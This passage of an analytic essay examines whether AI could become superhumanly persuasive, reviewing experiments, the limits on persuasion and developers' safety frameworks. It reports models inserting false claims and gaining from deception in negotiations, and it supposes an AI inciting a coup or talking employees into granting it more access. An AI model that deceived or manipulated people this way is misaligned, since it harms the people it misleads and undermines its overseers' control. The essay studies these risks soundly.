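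GPT-5.2 may have been able to persuade other models but declined to, since it also mostly did not follow instructions to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), another study of models persuading models, likewise found no clear ranking, because performance varied so much between settings.

However, AI listeners are a poor substitute for people. In the attitude task, even the least successful persuader shifted its listener's attitude in more than four out of five attempts. Liu and colleagues think this is because developers train models to please their users. A persuader that does well with such a listener may not be especially good at persuading a sceptical human.

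The evidence from human listeners suggests that a model's capability and persuasiveness are linked, but loosely. Newer models tend to persuade better, but some very capable models persuade worse than their rivals, and the results show no sudden jump in persuasiveness.

### Why there could still be a jump

In October 2023, Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted by Tadepalli). By 2026, AI was already superhumanly persuasive in text conversations about policy. But Altman predicted only the order of events, so being right about that wouldn't show how far AI persuasion could exceed human ability. His forecast also fits awkwardly with Musk's, because if superhuman persuasion comes first, people could be in danger from systems that are not yet superintelligent.

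One reason to expect a jump in persuasiveness is that AI could practise far more than any human. The professional canvassers in the 2026 contest had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The reward model in the *Levers* study was trained on about 56,000 conversations. A chatbot service with a billion conversations a day would have that many in about five seconds. Import AI describes a Google DeepMind paper in which a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, each of which could pass on what it learned.

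Ordinary chat logs are less useful than this suggests, because they seldom record what a person believed before and after the conversation. The reward model also made little difference to commercial models, but the researchers used it only to choose among candidate replies. Training the model directly on whether people changed their minds might have a larger effect, but the studies of commercial models described here did not try it.

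Damon Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them truthfully that it is in their interest. An AI could look for actions that benefit both itself and the other person, then present honest evidence that they do. Since it could also use other methods, its skill at finding such deals sets a lower bound on its persuasiveness. Binder expects that bound alone to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent AI.

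His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s, a post with little formal power. Johnson learned what committee seats, votes and campaign money each senator wanted, and treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he kept finding deals that left them better off, and they owed him for it.

An AI could do this with far more people. Johnson's Senate had 96 members, which makes 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 pairs who might have something to trade. A million people make about 500 billion pairs. Most pairs will have nothing worth trading, but no human broker could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

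To find these deals, an AI must learn what people want, and current models can be bad at asking. In the persuasion game by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 asked few questions, but it won nearly every game in the last experiment when it could see what people wanted. That supports Binder's view that information about people's goals would be very valuable to a persuader, at least where one option really suits those people.

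Other results suggest that honest deals may not be the easiest method. In the negotiations between models in *Inter-Agent Influence*, deception raised a negotiator's average outcome by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion raised it little, because more of the negotiations ended without a deal. Models also made false claims despite instructions to persuade without making anything up. In three of the study's other settings, 57% of conversations with those instructions contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of conversations without them.

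Even if Binder is right, someone who accepts a good offer has not been one-shotted. Their values are intact, and they may be glad of the deal years later. Binder worries that if everyone accepts, each person gains from their own deal, but together they give the AI money, information and influence they would rather it didn't have. One person who refuses loses the benefit and barely slows the AI down.

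Linch is also worried about much more than single conversations. In his October article, he placed current AI's persuasiveness between that of the median human and the median professional. In December, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), he kept that estimate for the world at large but placed AI between professionals and the best humans in experiments. He thinks AI could become much more persuasive than the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so soon.

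Part of his case is that a 14-minute chat leaves many forms of persuasion untested. For example, an AI could convince each of a country's generals that all the others support a coup. Generals who believe this may join without coming to like the idea, and the claim then becomes true. A trend in attitude scores can't rule out an AI that is good at this kind of persuasion, or at building a relationship over months.

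It can't support the prediction either. Linch himself observes that people in persuasion-heavy jobs such as sales use AI about as much as other office workers do, and much less than programmers do, which is surprising if AI is already so good at their work. After an assessment in November of how much AI is speeding up AI research, he now considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do that research entirely by itself.

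### An able persuader or a cognitive exploit

Linch imagines a superhuman persuader that would be clearly better than Bill Clinton at politics or than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy, but would still persuade by recognisable means. He distinguishes this from a *cognitive exploit*, an input that would hijack a person's thinking whatever they believed or wanted beforehand, much as a software exploit can make a program run commands its designers never intended.

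Linch doesn't think superhuman persuasion requires cognitive exploits. But the strongest reading of "one-shotted" does require them, because a single message would have to bypass the judgement of an unwilling, well-informed person to overturn their beliefs for good. Even a brilliant politician needs time, allies and something to offer, and some people will vote against them anyway.

The comparison with software suggests why such messages would be hard to find. Every copy of a program runs the same code, so an attacker can test millions of inputs on their own computer, then use one that works against everyone running the program. Brains differ, and an attacker has no copy of Musk's brain to test messages on. A failed attempt on Musk himself may also put him on his guard.

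A superintelligence might get around this by simulating the people it wants to persuade, but the simulations would have to be far more accurate than today's models can produce. An AI that practised on the agreeable chatbot listeners in the Shanghai experiments would learn phrases that work on chatbots but might not work on people.

Some inputs do bypass human reasoning, such as flashing lights that trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. But an exploit of the kind Musk's slang suggests would have to do something as specific as giving someone a new belief or making them hand over their savings. The closest cases are people whose delusions grew while they used chatbots, but that usually took far more than one message.

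None of this rules out cognitive exploits. Few people in 2010 would have guessed that adding faint, carefully chosen noise to a photograph could make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. But that discovery depended on access to the inside of the classifier, and no persuader has that kind of access to a human brain. For now, it is reasonable to extrapolate from the evidence that a superintelligence would be an able persuader, but the idea that it could find a cognitive exploit is speculation.

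### What could hold persuasion back

A listener who reasons well is protected by what they already believe. Suppose such a person thinks a claim has probability p of being true and will act on it once their confidence reaches t. They also know how the persuader selects its evidence. Before the conversation, the average of the confidence levels they might end up with must equal p. If they expected to become more confident on average, they should be more confident already. Now let q be the chance that they end up at t or above. Their average later confidence is then at least q × t, so

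q × t ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ p / t.

If a person starts out 10% confident in a claim and acts on it only at 50% confidence, no persuader can get them to act more than 20% of the time. If they start at 1%, the limit is 2%. Intelligence doesn't raise these limits, because they depend only on the person's starting confidence and how confident they must be to act.

Real people rarely know how a persuader chose its evidence, and they reason imperfectly. Participants in the conspiracy experiments, for example, would have discounted much of what GPT-4o told them if they had known the researchers had assigned its side. A superintelligence could exceed the limit by exploiting these weaknesses, but no experiment has shown by how much.

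Reading speed limits how much more persuasive an AI can become by adding claims. A person reading nonstop at roughly 240 words a minute could read less than twice as much text as the AI in the contest sent in the same time. If the number of claims rose in proportion, the relation between claims and persuasion in the contest suggests a gain of about two points. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters.

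This limit applies only to persuading people with a large volume of facts, and there may be other ways to persuade them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, attitudes changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. The use of sources and numbers made no detectable difference. The chatbots may have suggested actions mainly to people who were already changing their minds, so this doesn't prove that the suggestions worked. But it is a reason to doubt that an AI must present a large number of facts to be persuasive.

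Distrust seems to protect people only partly from AI persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message warning that the model was biased against their party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The model was correcting mistakes in this study, and people might resist more if they caught it lying. But an AI could also gain people's trust by being useful for months before trying to persuade them.

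Rival AIs could do more, because if two equally good persuaders argue opposite sides to the same person, much of their influence may cancel out. Binder suggests a "guardian-angel" AI that compares offers and negotiates for its user. The defending AI may not need to be as capable as the persuader. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model, to hold its position under pressure, and its average change of opinion fell by 62%, even though the persuaders included much larger models. However, the training rewarded it for keeping its position, so it may also have learned to resist good arguments.

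This defence depends on the two sides staying roughly equal and on people hearing both. Binder doubts that the sides would stay equal, because a slightly better AI could use its gains to improve further. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has the same AI, its developer can favour one side by deciding which positions it will argue for.

A superintelligence would also have to get people's attention, which is hard, as the response rates to campaign texts show. Even if it wrote much better opening messages, platforms could require proof of identity before letting it contact anyone.

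Together, these limits make it unlikely that AI will keep getting more persuasive simply by using more words or more parameters, but they don't show that its persuasiveness is near its maximum today. Limits on reading and attention constrain a stranger who approaches someone far more than an assistant that person already trusts and talks to every day, and rival AIs no longer provide protection if one system becomes more capable than the rest.

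### How developers treat the risk

Google DeepMind has the most detailed policy of the three developers considered here. Its safety framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In September 2025, the company added one for "harmful manipulation". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The definition doesn't include a number, so it's unclear whether a 13-point shift on a policy question would count.

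Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the threshold. The company tests models for early warning signs and sets an alert level below the threshold. Its manipulation tests include experiments with human participants, like those Akbulut and colleagues ran. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses manipulative techniques doesn't reliably predict whether it succeeds, so a company that only counted such techniques in transcripts could miss a dangerous model.

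The framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to harm others. If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it to the public, but not before using it inside the company. Exempting internal use makes sense if the danger is a fraudster with an account, but less so if it is an AI that talks employees into giving it more access, because employees would be among the first people to use it. The framework addresses misaligned AI separately, through thresholds for stealth and for AI research ability.

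Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls research on severe manipulation risk "nascent" and describes both the threshold and the assessment as exploratory.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had made persuasion one of four tracked risks. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to what Musk predicts. OpenAI planned instead to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

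Those measures can catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but unlike a capability threshold, they don't commit a company to act when a new model is much more persuasive than the last. The timing was also unfortunate, since the contest in which AI beat champion debaters began only six months later.

Musk's own company, xAI, does assess the risk. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in its assessment of "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve good or bad purposes, and treats loss of control separately. Like Google DeepMind, xAI therefore groups manipulation with abilities that people might misuse.

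Developers can also reduce the danger by training models to refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, follows up a test in which many leading models readily tried to persuade people to commit crimes when asked. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had since improved, while Google's had got worse. Google's manipulation threshold evidently did not ensure that its models would refuse such requests.
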